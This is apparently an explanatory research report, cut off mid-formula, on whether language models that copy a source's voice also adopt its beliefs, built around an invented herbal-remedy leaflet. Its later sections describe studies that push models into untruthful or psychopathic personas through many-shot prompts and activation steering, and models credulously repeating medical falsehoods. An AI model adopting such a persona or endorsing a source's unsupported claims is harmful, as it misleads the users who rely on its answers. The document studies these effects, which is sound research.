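# Whether adopting a source document's voice makes language models adopt its beliefs

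## What do voice and belief mean for a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that writes by continuing the text it already has. People use these models to summarise reports, answer questions about documents and search the web, so a model's answer often comes straight after a passage that somebody else wrote. The answer tends to pick up the style of that passage, and sometimes also the writer's opinions or factual errors. The imitation may lead to the agreement, so that a model that starts to sound like a salesman also starts to believe the sales pitch. Testing that idea requires being clear about what "sound like" and "believe" mean for a language model.

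### From context to text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context is all the text in front of it, including instructions, documents and earlier turns of a conversation. The model uses this context to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. A document in the context can therefore affect every word that comes after it. The model's own words can do the same, so a cheerful first sentence can affect the second.

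The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict what comes next in books, news articles, code and web forums, which produces a base model. A base model with an advertising leaflet in its context will most likely write more advertising. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting the training text accurately requires modelling the people who wrote it or appear in it, including their goals, personality traits and writing styles. They call each character that a language model can simulate this way a persona.

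Developers then fine-tune the base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, here conversations between a user and an assistant. The resulting instruction-tuned model will summarise the leaflet when a user asks for a summary, but it still works by continuing a sequence of tokens, as the base model does. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, describes a conversation as one such sequence. Markers called role tags show who wrote each part. If a programmer leaves out the tag that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

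OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. Quoted text and tool output, such as a fetched web page, have no authority by default, so the model should ignore any instructions in them. This rule doesn't cover how far the model should believe a document. A model could ignore a leaflet's "Order today!" and still accept all its medical claims. Under Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a similar document, Claude should both treat instructions in a document as information and be sceptical of content from unreliable websites.

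### Voice and claim

Here, voice means the recognisable manner of a text: its word choice, tone, sentence shape and degree of certainty. Linguists who study large collections of text would separate style from register. In *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, Yang and Carpuat (2025) describe style as the language habits of a person or group, such as Shakespeare, and register as the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a clinical note, a sales page or a chat message. The features of a register serve a practical purpose. For example, a clinical note is terse, whoever wrote it, because a colleague has to use it quickly.

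Register and an author's own style are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, a 2021 survey, found no agreement among scholars on how register differs from genre, or on what exactly separates either from style. Measurements can also mix register with individual style. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023) describes an early pilot using counts of common words, in which the two largest patterns of variation mainly reflected register and differences between authors appeared only in the third. "Voice" therefore covers both here, and a researcher who reports that a model copied an author's voice may have measured mostly register.

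Stance is the position or attitude a text takes towards its subject. Yang and Carpuat call positive and negative sentiment arguably closer to content than to style, though software researchers often classify it as style. Yang and Carpuat's view is right for the purposes of this report, because a person can recommend a remedy in very dry prose. A claim is a statement that evidence could support or refute. Credulity is readiness to accept a claim without the evidence it needs. In *Medical False Statements*, Dennstädt uses the word for what researchers at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York tested when they gave language models medical falsehoods.

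Degree of certainty is hard to classify because it is part of the voice but can also change the claim. Annotators for *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) asked whether any possible evidence could support one wording and not the other. Their guidelines treat "consistently outperforms" and "arguably outperforms" as the same claim. That seems lenient, since a single bad result would count against "consistently" but not "arguably". *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) is stricter and counts a change from "causes" to "may contribute to" as a weakened claim. The stricter rule is safer for a study of belief, because a hedge changes how much a reader ought to believe the claim.

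### A leaflet and four summaries

In this invented example, a shop prints a leaflet for a fictional herbal remedy called sollow root: "Say goodbye to sleepless nights! Nature's gentlest secret halves the time it takes to drift off!" The leaflet mentions no trial. A user gives it to a model and asks for a summary.

| Kind of summary | What the model might write |
|---|---|
| Neutral and sceptical | According to the seller, sollow root halves the time it takes to fall asleep. The leaflet contains no evidence for this. |
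| Enthusiastic but attributed | Goodbye, restless nights! That's the promise from the makers of sollow root, who say it halves the time it takes to drift off! |
| Neutral but credulous | Sollow root is a herbal remedy that halves the time it takes to fall asleep. |
| Enthusiastic and credulous | Struggling to sleep? Sollow root works wonders, and you'll drift off in half the time! |

All four summaries repeat the claim, so repetition alone can't show whether a model believes it. The enthusiastic but attributed summary uses the leaflet's voice without endorsing the claim. The neutral but credulous one is probably more dangerous, because it asserts the claim without that voice, and readers can't tell from its tone that the source is a shopkeeper.

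A model that writes "sollow root halves the time" without attributing the claim may still not be endorsing it. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions, which a speaker puts forward as true, from performative ones, which both sides know are not being put forward as true. Its constitution adds the example of a user who asks what a tarot card means. Claude can explain the card without vouching for tarot. A summary might work in the same way, with "the leaflet says" understood throughout. Someone would have to ask the model a further question to find out whether it endorses the claim.

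### What counts as belief

Philosophers and engineers dispute whether a model ever believes a text or only plays a role. Researchers can still measure a model's answers, actions, and internal processing, all of which belief should affect.

A model's answers are the easiest evidence of its beliefs to collect. Its stated belief is what it says when someone asks whether a thing is true or right, and its prior knowledge is what it would answer from training alone, with no document in the context. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write a shift in stated belief as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c). These are the probabilities of answer y to question x with an empty context and with context c. A related score, the context-following rate, is the share of answers that agree with the document among those that agree with either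 the document or prior knowledge. If 30 answers out of 100 agree with the document, 50 agree with prior knowledge and 20 agree with neither, the rate is 30 / (30 + 50), or 37.5%. The rate leaves out the other 20 answers, which may include the most careful ones.

Strong models' stated answers are a fairly good guide to their beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including screening for kidney disease. They then tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict answers they had set aside for testing. For the most capable models, it ranked these answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, and the probabilities those models stated outright were good measures of the hidden number.

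A weak model's answers may not reflect the information it holds internally. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters answered yes on all 1,200 trials of a balanced test, scoring exactly 50%, while a classifier that read its internal activity got 89.8% right. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) also warns that a question asked afterwards may reveal only what the model favours at that moment, rather than a belief it already held.

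Researchers can check a model's stated beliefs against its actions. Geng and colleagues gave models tasks in which each choice of tool implied a stance. In such a task, an assistant with the leaflet in its context might order the root or book a doctor's appointment. After GPT-5 researched political topics on the web, its stated beliefs shifted in 1.7% of cases, but its behaviour shifted in 9.9%. Actions also depend on goals and instructions, so a model that orders the root may simply be doing what its user seems to want.

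A model may also fail to act on what it has correctly reported. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and moved that way anyway. They also estimated how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the model's apparent belief. The average loss was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first, so an immediate choice is probably weaker evidence of belief. These figures are rough because the estimated values behind them predicted fewer than half of the model's moves.

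Researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activity. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) recorded a model's activity at the end of 800 true and 800 false statements and trained a probe to tell the two groups apart. The probe scores a new statement by how closely the model's activity resembles its activity on true ones. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) stresses that a high success rate does not prove that a probe detects truth. Sturgeon and colleagues grant that theirs may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear. This is a serious worry for the leaflet, because reading one sentence about sollow root is enough to make a similar one more likely.

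Sturgeon and colleagues therefore added two tests of behaviour. They challenge the model ("Are you sure?") to see whether it stands by the claim, and they ask it a question whose answer depends on the claim. For the leaflet, the question could be "My sister takes an hour to fall asleep. How long will it take her with the root?" An answer of half an hour, with no caveat, would be better evidence of belief than any sentence in the summary.

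### Three causal pictures

Suppose the model writes the enthusiastic and credulous summary, then answers yes when the user asks whether the root works. One explanation is that voice causes belief. A model's words become part of its context, so after it has written cheerful, unhedged sentences in the leaflet's style, the most likely continuation is more endorsement.

Alternatively, a third factor may cause both the voice and the belief. The best candidate is the author the model infers. Exclamation marks and missing evidence suggest a certain kind of writer, and inferring that writer makes both the writer's tone and opinions more likely in the model's output. Marks and colleagues discuss a case from training in which a model that learned to use archaic bird names also stated that the United States has 38 states. On their account, the old names made a nineteenth-century speaker more probable,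 which made outdated geography more probable too. A document's content could also be the common cause, if startling claims lead the model to write lively prose and, separately, to agree with them.

Voice and belief may instead be independent. The model would then copy tone by one process and weigh claims by another, and the two would coincide here because sales leaflets happen to combine exclamation marks with thin evidence.

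Under the inferred-author picture, the leaflet's voice has some effect on the model's beliefs because it helps to identify the writer, but the model's own imitation of that voice has none. A model that wrote its summary in flat, clinical prose would then be just as credulous afterwards.

### The separating experiment

To tell these pictures apart, an experimenter would first rewrite the leaflet in several voices without changing its claims, then change the claims without changing the voice. After showing the model each version, the experimenter would ask about the root and about matters the leaflet never mentions, such as whether natural remedies are safer than synthetic drugs or whether drug companies deserve trust. Asking the same questions without the leaflet would give a baseline.

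| If this is true | Same claims, new voice | Same voice, new claims | Matters never mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice causes belief | Belief changes along with the copied voice | The push towards acceptance stays about the same | Perhaps a general readiness to agree |
| The inferred author causes both | Belief changes along with the apparent author | Belief changes where the claims suggest a different author | Answers move towards that author's likely opinions |
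| The content causes both | Belief stays put | Belief and the summary's voice both change | Little change |
| They are independent | Only the summary's voice changes | Only belief changes | No change that follows the voice |

The questions about drug companies help distinguish a model that is producing a herbal-remedy seller's opinions from one that has only become more agreeable. The first would express less trust in the companies, whereas the second would probably express more.

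In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) applied much of this design to consumer complaints about US financial firms. Two models rewrote each complaint in 36 versions that varied the writer's apparent age, location, education and social status, with instructions to preserve every fact. Three AI systems then chose a remedy. Separate edits were meant to change the facts but keep the wording the same, for instance by adding a documented bank error. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to facts than to style.

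Versions of the same complaint in different styles still led to different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. In the one system where Priest could break this variation down, the guise accounted for about 1.6% of it, and most of the rest came from which model did the rewriting, chance differences in paraphrase, the order of the options and noise. Without several paraphrases in the same voice, researchers running a leaflet experiment would easily mistake such noise for an effect of voice. Rewriting can also change the facts despite instructions to preserve them, and two outside models flagged material changes in 3.3% and 11.7% of the rewrites. The claim-by-claim check in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, which marks each claim as kept, weakened, narrowed or dropped, would catch many of these. Priest's systems returned only a choice of remedy or a set of probabilities, so the study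 could not show whether they would also have copied the complainants' style.

The Mount Sinai study is hard to interpret because claims and voice varied together. According to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026), the 20 models in the study fell for errors in doctors' discharge notes more often than for errors in social media conversations. But according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation*, the researchers had inserted false recommendations into the hospital notes and taken other falsehoods from online forums. The models may have trusted the clinical register, or the errors in the notes may have been more plausible.

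A stronger test would check whether the model's beliefs shift more when it copies more of the leaflet's style. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) measured linguistic convergence, the movement of a model's style towards the text it is responding to, by scoring a range of features against a random control and a human baseline. An experimenter could score every summary of the leaflet for convergence and compare the scores with the changes in the model's answer about the root. If imitation drives belief, the summaries that sound most like the leaflet should be followed by the largest changes. The summaries compared must all be of the same leaflet, because a different leaflet might increase both convergence and the change in the answer.

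Even then, a correlation between copying the voice and adopting the belief would not rule out the inferred author as the cause, since a strong impression of the writer on one run could increase both. Experimenters can avoid this problem by controlling the amount of copying directly. They could tell the model to write plainly, but that may also call up a more sceptical persona. A cleaner method is to use text the model never wrote, which OpenAI's specification lets developers place in the assistant's turn. Experimenters could write two attributed summaries of the same leaflet, one enthusiastic and one flat, put each in the model's turn, and then ask whether sollow root works. If the answers are the same, the voice of the summary is not what changes the model's belief.

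## Do models copy the voice of the text they are given?

In conversation, language models adopt the style of the text they are given, often more closely than a person would. There is less evidence about documents, and it suggests that assistants keep much of their own style.

People also adjust their language to whoever they are talking to, which linguists call accommodation. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) describes two theories of why. In the social theory, speakers move towards the style of people they want to be close to and sometimes away from the style of outsiders. In the priming theory, hearing a word or sentence pattern makes it easier to produce, usually without the speaker noticing.

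### Replies in a conversation

*Do language models accommodate their users?* tested whether models do something similar. The researchers took existing conversations between two people and had a model replace one of the speakers from the sixth turn onwards. They instructed the model to continue the conversation but didn't mention style. They tested four sizes each of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions, for a total of 16 models. They used 707 everyday conversations from the DailyDialog collection, 1,000 conversations from film scripts and 1,000 radio interviews from the US broadcaster NPR.

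The researchers scored each reply by its similarity to the turn just before it. They also scored the original speaker's line at that point and an utterance picked at random from the same collection. The random utterance's score measures how similar two turns are by chance.

The length score is 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two turns. A 10-word question with a 30-word answer scores 0.5, and two turns of equal length score 1. The same formula compares how often the turns use each of nine classes of function words, such as pronouns, articles and conjunctions. These words reveal little about the topic, and speakers rarely choose them deliberately, so they are a good sign of style. The other two measures are the overlap in proper nouns and the share of words in the reply that the previous turn didn't contain. With 16 models and three collections, each measure gave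 48 comparisons.

| Measure | What counts as convergence | Model closer than a random utterance | Model closer than the human reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Turns of similar length | 39 of 48 | 30 of 48 |
| Function words | Similar rates of use | 44 of 48 | 5 to 27 of 48, depending on the class |
| Proper nouns | More repeated names | 48 of 48 | 17 of 48 |
| New words | Fewer new words | 41 of 48 | 38 of 48 |

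The length results are doubtful. In the published tables, every model has the same length score for the film scripts as for the radio interviews, to five decimal places, which looks like a copying mistake. If it is, up to a third of the length comparisons could be wrong. The other measures don't have this problem.

A model can also score as closer to the previous turn than a human does without imitating that turn. The largest base Llama model used fewer quantifiers ("some", "many") than people did, whether or not the previous turn contained one. Most turns contain none, so a model that rarely uses them will match most turns. In one exchange, a customer says "I will take ten." The human florist offers to add "some baby's breath", while the model asks about delivery and gets the better score because its reply has no quantifier.

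Base models generally converged more than instruction-tuned ones. In DailyDialog, 66% to 69% of the words in a base model's reply were new, compared with 70% to 76% for tuned models and 76% for people. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning encourages models to add information. Larger models converged slightly less than smaller ones, but that trend wasn't statistically significant.

Proper nouns are the exception. In DailyDialog, their overlap was 1.5% for people, 1.4% to 2.2% for base models and 3.7% to 6.7% for tuned models. An assistant may repeat a name just to show that it has understood the question, so the higher overlap in tuned models is weak evidence that they copy a voice. In the radio interviews, the overlap for people was 26%, and hardly any model exceeded it.

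Fine-tuning also seems to weaken the imitation of grammar, once the length of the replies is taken into account. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, parsed the same models' DailyDialog replies and counted how many grammatical patterns they reused from the previous turn. All 16 models reused more patterns from the turn they were answering than from an unrelated turn, although a shared topic may explain part of this. Tuned models reused 19% to 26% of the patterns, and base models reused 14% to 17%. But tuned models' replies had more grammatical variety and also overlapped more with unrelated turns. Among replies with the same number of patterns, the odds of reuse were about 40% lower for tuned models.

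### Why models do it

*Do language models accommodate their users?* attributes models' convergence on a user's style to pretraining, because many training documents have a single author who keeps to one style. People match each other's style partly for social reasons, which a model doesn't have. The researchers also note that models and people converge on different classes of function words, which would be odd if the same mechanism caused both.

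If models are only continuing a text, they should copy its style even outside a conversation. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, tested this on base models with pairs of unconnected sentences. After a sentence like "The woman gave the book to the man", a model was more likely to complete "The student sent the" with the same "to" pattern. The effect was stronger when the second sentence was about a person from the first.

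Another result from the conversation study fits this explanation. On most measures, a model's first reply resembled the earlier lines of the character it had taken over more than those of the other speaker, and human replies showed the same pattern. The model was therefore continuing its own character's voice as well as echoing its partner's. A model that summarises the sollow root leaflet is writing as the assistant, not the shopkeeper, which should make its style less like the leaflet's.

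### Convergence in real chats

These experiments used fairly small models and other people's conversations. In *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025) instead had copies of GPT-4o, each told to write in a different way, discuss what makes a day good. The copies' grammar grew more alike as they talked. The odds that a grammatical pattern in the second half of a conversation had come up in the partner's first half were about 22% higher than the odds that it had come up in an unrelated conversation. The figure for human phone calls was 26%. The causes may differ, though. Kandra and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o adapts over long stretches because, unlike people, it has the exact words of the whole conversation available.

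Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, studied logs of real ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 era, in eight languages. She measured how much more likely a reply was to contain a type of word if the previous message did. For function words in English, the average increase was 6.8 percentage points for ChatGPT and 3.5 for its users. For people talking to each other, it was between 2.0 and 3.6. For common nouns, it was 44.2 points for ChatGPT and 14.1 for users. Topic probably explains much of the noun result, since an answer to a question about a recipe will tend to contain the word "recipe", but it is less likely to explain the result for function words. In all eight languages, ChatGPT converged toward its users more than they converged toward it.

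In 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, Chen and colleagues compared the function words in each reply with those of the user in that conversation and those of a random user. Replies were closer to the user in the conversation, and the gap was 1.8 times as large as the equivalent gap for users. It was largest in the first reply, at 0.171 on their similarity scale, and then settled at about 0.068. A summary is often a first reply too, but in these chats the model was matching a person's message, which may not have included a document.

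### Documents

There is little direct evidence on how much an ordinary summary or answer takes on the style of its source, except in politics, where researchers have studied whether models pick up vocabulary from retrieved texts. Most experiments instead ask the model to continue a document or imitate its author. A model that can't copy a voice on request is unlikely to copy it fully by accident, but a model that can copy it won't necessarily do so when it isn't asked to.

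Some models can closely match the style of a text they continue. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) gave models the first 500 words of texts from many genres and compared each continuation with what the author wrote next. They placed both on six scales, such as how narrative a text is and how much it depends on the reader knowing the situation. Continuations by the best base model, the largest Llama 3.1, differed in style from the human texts only about as much as the first and second parts of those texts differed from each other. Most models strayed further, and they shared a tendency towards denser information and more explicit references. In Czech, the best model did about as badly as the worst ones in English, so a voice may be harder to copy in a language with less training data.

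Imitating an author on a new topic is harder. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, showed six assistants three Amazon reviews by one person and asked for a review of a different kind of product in the same style. They used a program trained to recognise authors to test whether the result could pass as that person's work. Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time and the other five between 0% and 2.5%. For those five, the average distance from the target author was at least as large as the distance between two unrelated human reviewers.

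Gemini's success came largely from copying. Its reviews contained 743 sentences that matched the examples word for word, and 690 even when the prompt told it not to copy. Only 58 sentences matched between the authors' own sets of reviews. This matters for studies of belief because a model that copies whole sentences also copies the claims in them, and a measure of style alone would count that as a copied voice. Gupta and Ishihara tested the models available in January 2026, and newer ones may imitate better.

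*Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026), the closest test of retrieved documents, found a similar result. A system fetched a user's earlier stories and put them in the context before the model continued a new one. This shifted the style only about a tenth as much as fine-tuning did. The paper concludes that retrieval cannot bias what a model generates, which is too strong given how readily models match the other speaker's style in conversation. The continuations were also short, typically about 22 tokens, and the writers shared a genre, so there was little individual style to detect.

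### The assistant's own style

Fine-tuning gives assistants a default style that is hard to change by showing them other text. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) asked seven fine-tuned models to write in five registers, including news reports, academic introductions and casual speech. They counted 67 features of vocabulary and grammar. Giving the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little, and no model came within the normal range of human variation in any register. Models from the same family resembled one another, even when they differed greatly in size. All seven used longer words than people did.

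The same habits appear when a model continues a human text. According to a summary in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), tuned models that continued 500-word human passages used present participle clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", two to five times as often as people.

The assistant persona seems to be part of the reason models stray from an author's style. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo either a short instruction to continue in the same style or the long description of ChatGPT that the product used in 2023. The model strayed much further from the author's style with the long description. The wording of the request also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the persona's effect, but the result fits the idea that a model's voice depends on the persona it is given.

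When models edit a document, they can replace its voice with their house style. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that were asked for minimal edits to people's essays still cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and used 40% to 87% more adjectives, which made the essays more formal and less personal. Human editors typically changed the frequency of any word class by less than 5%. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) likewise found that when models polished or rephrased texts, the range of styles narrowed but the meaning stayed the same. A model can evidently keep a document's content without its voice, as in the neutral but credulous summary of the leaflet.

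The experiments show that models copy the text they are given, reliably in conversation and less so with documents, but they don't test whether models also come to agree with it, since none of the researchers asked a model whether anything it had read was true. Eberstadt found that all 16 models' replies were closer in meaning to the previous turn than human replies were, but the score she used would probably rate "sollow root works" and "sollow root doesn't work" as very similar. *Characterizing the spiral*, an article on delusions linked to chatbots, treats copying a user's words and grammar separately from developing a shared understanding with them.

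## Why might a voice bring beliefs with it?

According to the inferred-author picture, a document's style can affect the opinions a model expresses because writers who share a style tend to share opinions. This argument works well for a model that continues a document as its author, but it needs an extra step for an assistant that reads the document and then answers as itself.

### From style to author to opinion

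Andreas (2022) argued in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model can infer properties of a text's likely author, and that these properties then shape what the model writes, much as intentions shape what a person says. For example, after "Say goodbye to sleepless nights!", a model that infers the author is selling something can rate "Order now" as a more likely continuation than "The trial had several limitations".

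Current models can infer a great deal about authors. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the author of a single text without web access or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. The models did far worse with writers they hardly knew from training. Claude Opus 5.5 did not identify the author of any of the 91 stories by unknown writers. A model reading the shopkeeper's sollow root leaflet could at best infer what type of person wrote it.

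A text's content can also give clues to its source. Desai and colleagues also asked models to judge separately who had supplied a text's ideas and who had written its prose. When a person had supplied the ideas but an AI had written or polished the prose, Fable 5.2 credited the ideas to a human 99% of the time. Paraphrasing a text with AI hid its author only partly, because clues in the content survived. This complicates the separating experiment, since a leaflet rewritten in flat prose may still seem to come from a seller.

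Some evidence suggests that style and opinion go together, at least in politics. *Publishing patterns reflect political polarization in news media* (2021) compared articles from two politically divided clusters on 83 features of language, including pronouns, punctuation and emotional words, and found many significant differences. It also cites a study of Twitter in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use words expressing negative emotion. But people use such words partly because of their topic, and a difference across a large collection may reveal little about one author.

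### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to truth in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Models learn from an unlabelled mix of web text that includes both public health advice and conspiracy theories, yet probes can partly separate true statements from false ones in a model's internal activity. Their explanation, the persona hypothesis, is that truthful sources share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model can group these sources into a truthful persona and unreliable ones into an untruthful persona, then answer in line with whichever the context suggests. A persona in this sense is a cluster of sources rather than one character.

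The first experiment used Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. A probe given only the model's activity as it processed the question could predict better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. The model hadn't answered yet, so the signal must have come from the question, perhaps from its style or from a false assumption in it. The probe was fairly weak, scoring about 65% on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

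Joshi and colleagues next fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. Truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. When they trained it on false answers instead, truthful answers fell to 10%. Training on ordinary trivia or web search questions didn't help, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the rise. On a second set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while training on false ones lowered it to 31%. They also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so a model could score better just by contradicting the question more often.

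To find out where such personas come from, the researchers trained a small model from scratch on artificial arithmetic. Each line of training text named a speaker and gave an equation with an invented operator. Every operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. Truthful speakers used the true meaning at least 80% of the time, and untruthful speakers at most 20%. Three speakers used all four operators in the training text, but four others used only three. The researchers then tested how the model completed equations that named one of these four speakers and used the fourth operator.

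In one version, two of the three fully covered speakers were truthful about every operator and the third about none. The model then gave mostly true answers for a new speaker who had been truthful so far, and mostly false answers for one who had been untruthful. In the other version, each of the three speakers was truthful about only two operators, with little overlap. The model showed no clear pattern with the new speakers, although it had seen the true meaning of every operator from at least one speaker. It gave false answers even for the most truthful new speaker, because the most similar speaker in the training data was wrong about the missing operator. A model can therefore extend a speaker's reliability to a new subject if its training data contains speakers who are reliable across subjects.

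Probes also found both the true and the false answer in the model's activity just before it answered, whoever the speaker was. They read the true answer correctly in 92% to 100% of cases and the false one in 79% to 96%, compared with 24% to 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. The model seems to compute both answers and then output the one that fits the speaker. A persona could therefore change a model's answers without erasing the knowledge stored in it.

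The arithmetic experiment identifies each speaker with a label, so the model never has to recognise anyone by style. The result shows that a speaker's answers on one subject can predict their answers on another, but the evidence that a model can infer the speaker from style comes from Alpaca and is weaker.

Later work showed that a model can learn to separate true statements from false ones without cues from style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) proposed that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. They trained small models on pairs of statements that were either both correct or both random, with nothing in the wording to distinguish them. The models memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. They began to separate true from false internally only after about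 7,500 batches, and at about the same time they became less confident of the correct second statement when the first was wrong.

Llama 3 8B, an ordinary pretrained model, showed a similar sensitivity. In statements about which language somebody speaks, the correct answer was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. False claims in the leaflet could thus lead a model to predict more of them, even if the leaflet were written in a dry style.

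The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues studied nearly 3,000 news articles and found that two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But labels of this kind normally record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so "The minister did not resign" would count as containing a false event even if the sentence is true.

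It is also unclear whether a model has one general representation of truth that a persona could control. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) describes a recent proposal, the Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis, that models represent truth along several internal directions, some general and others specific to a subject. That would fit the results from Alpaca, where the probe worked much better on questions about economics than on those about stereotypes. If the proposal is right, writing about sleep in a dubious voice might have little effect on a model's answers about geography.

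### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate how style could bring an opinion with it. Suppose a text's author is either an enthusiast or a careful reporter, with odds of 1 to 9 before reading that it is the enthusiast. The enthusiast is 1.5 times as likely as the reporter to write each sentence in an enthusiastic style. The enthusiast has a 0.9 probability, and the reporter a 0.1 probability, of endorsing a disputed claim, such as that sollow root halves the time it takes to fall asleep.

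Suppose one author in ten is an enthusiast, and an enthusiast is 1.5 times as likely as another author to write each sentence we read. Suppose also that enthusiasts endorse the claim with probability 0.9 and other authors with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the author is an enthusiast after n sentences are (1/9) × 1.5ⁿ. If p is the corresponding probability, the author endorses the claim with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p).

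| Enthusiastic sentences | Odds of an enthusiast | Probability of an enthusiast | Probability that the author endorses the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 20 | 369 | 0.997 | 0.90 |

None of these sentences has to mention the claim. Ten cheerful sentences about the shop's opening hours would have the same effect.

The calculation assumes that the sentences are independent pieces of evidence once the type of author is known. Real sentences aren't, because an author who uses one exclamation mark will probably use another, and a shop may print everything from the same cheerful template. If ten sentences provided only as much evidence as three independent ones, the probability of endorsement would rise only to 0.32, instead of 0.79.

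The result also depends on how strongly the two types of author disagree. If the enthusiast endorsed the claim with probability 0.6 and the reporter with 0.4, ten sentences would raise the probability of endorsement only from 0.42 to 0.57. Even near certainty, based on style, that the author was the enthusiast would raise it only to about 0.6.

### Whose opinion is it?

The 0.79 in the table is the probability that the document's author endorses the claim. A user who asks an assistant whether sollow root works wants the assistant's view, which can differ from the author's. The assistant can be sure that an enthusiast wrote the leaflet and still answer that there is no evidence for the root. Similarly, the models that Desai and colleagues tested could name an author without having to write as that author. Recognising an enthusiast could even make an assistant less likely to believe the leaflet,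 because praise from somebody who praises everything is poor evidence.

The author's opinion becomes the model's answer only if the model merges the two speakers. In the example, suppose that the assistant endorses the claim with probability 0.1 when speaking for itself, and that with probability w the model answers as the leaflet's author instead. After ten enthusiastic sentences, the model endorses the claim with probability 0.79w + 0.1(1 − w). If it never merges the speakers, the leaflet's style has no effect and the probability stays at 0.1. The probability rises to 0.17 if the model merges them a tenth of the time, and to 0.79 only if it always does.

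A base model merges its own voice with the leaflet's by default, because its task is to continue the text. An instruction-tuned model has role tags to keep the two apart, although models sometimes attribute text to the wrong speaker. A user can also ask the model to merge them, for instance by telling it to write as the shopkeeper.

The model's own copying might also cause the merger, because any gushing sentences it writes appear in the assistant's turn, where they are evidence about what sort of character the assistant is. Imitation would then matter after all, and the "voice causes belief" and "inferred author" explanations would overlap.

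### Many examples of one persona

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) measured how the probability of a persona grows with evidence. They used many-shot prompts, which contain dozens or hundreds of examples of one behaviour, and tested five personas. Three had the traits of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The other two were a moral nihilist and somebody who believes life has no meaning.

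For each persona, the researchers had 1,000 questions, each asking whether the model would say a statement such as "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want." They put up to 128 of these questions in the prompt, each followed by the persona's yes-or-no answer, and measured the probability that the model would answer a new question as the persona would. Their main tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

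They also used activation steering, which means adding a chosen pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity as it runs. To get the pattern for a persona, they took the average activity on prompts that fit the persona and subtracted the average on contrasting prompts. Adding more of this pattern should make the persona more likely whatever the prompt contains. Their model of the two effects is:

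log o(c|x) = a · m + b + γN^(1−α)

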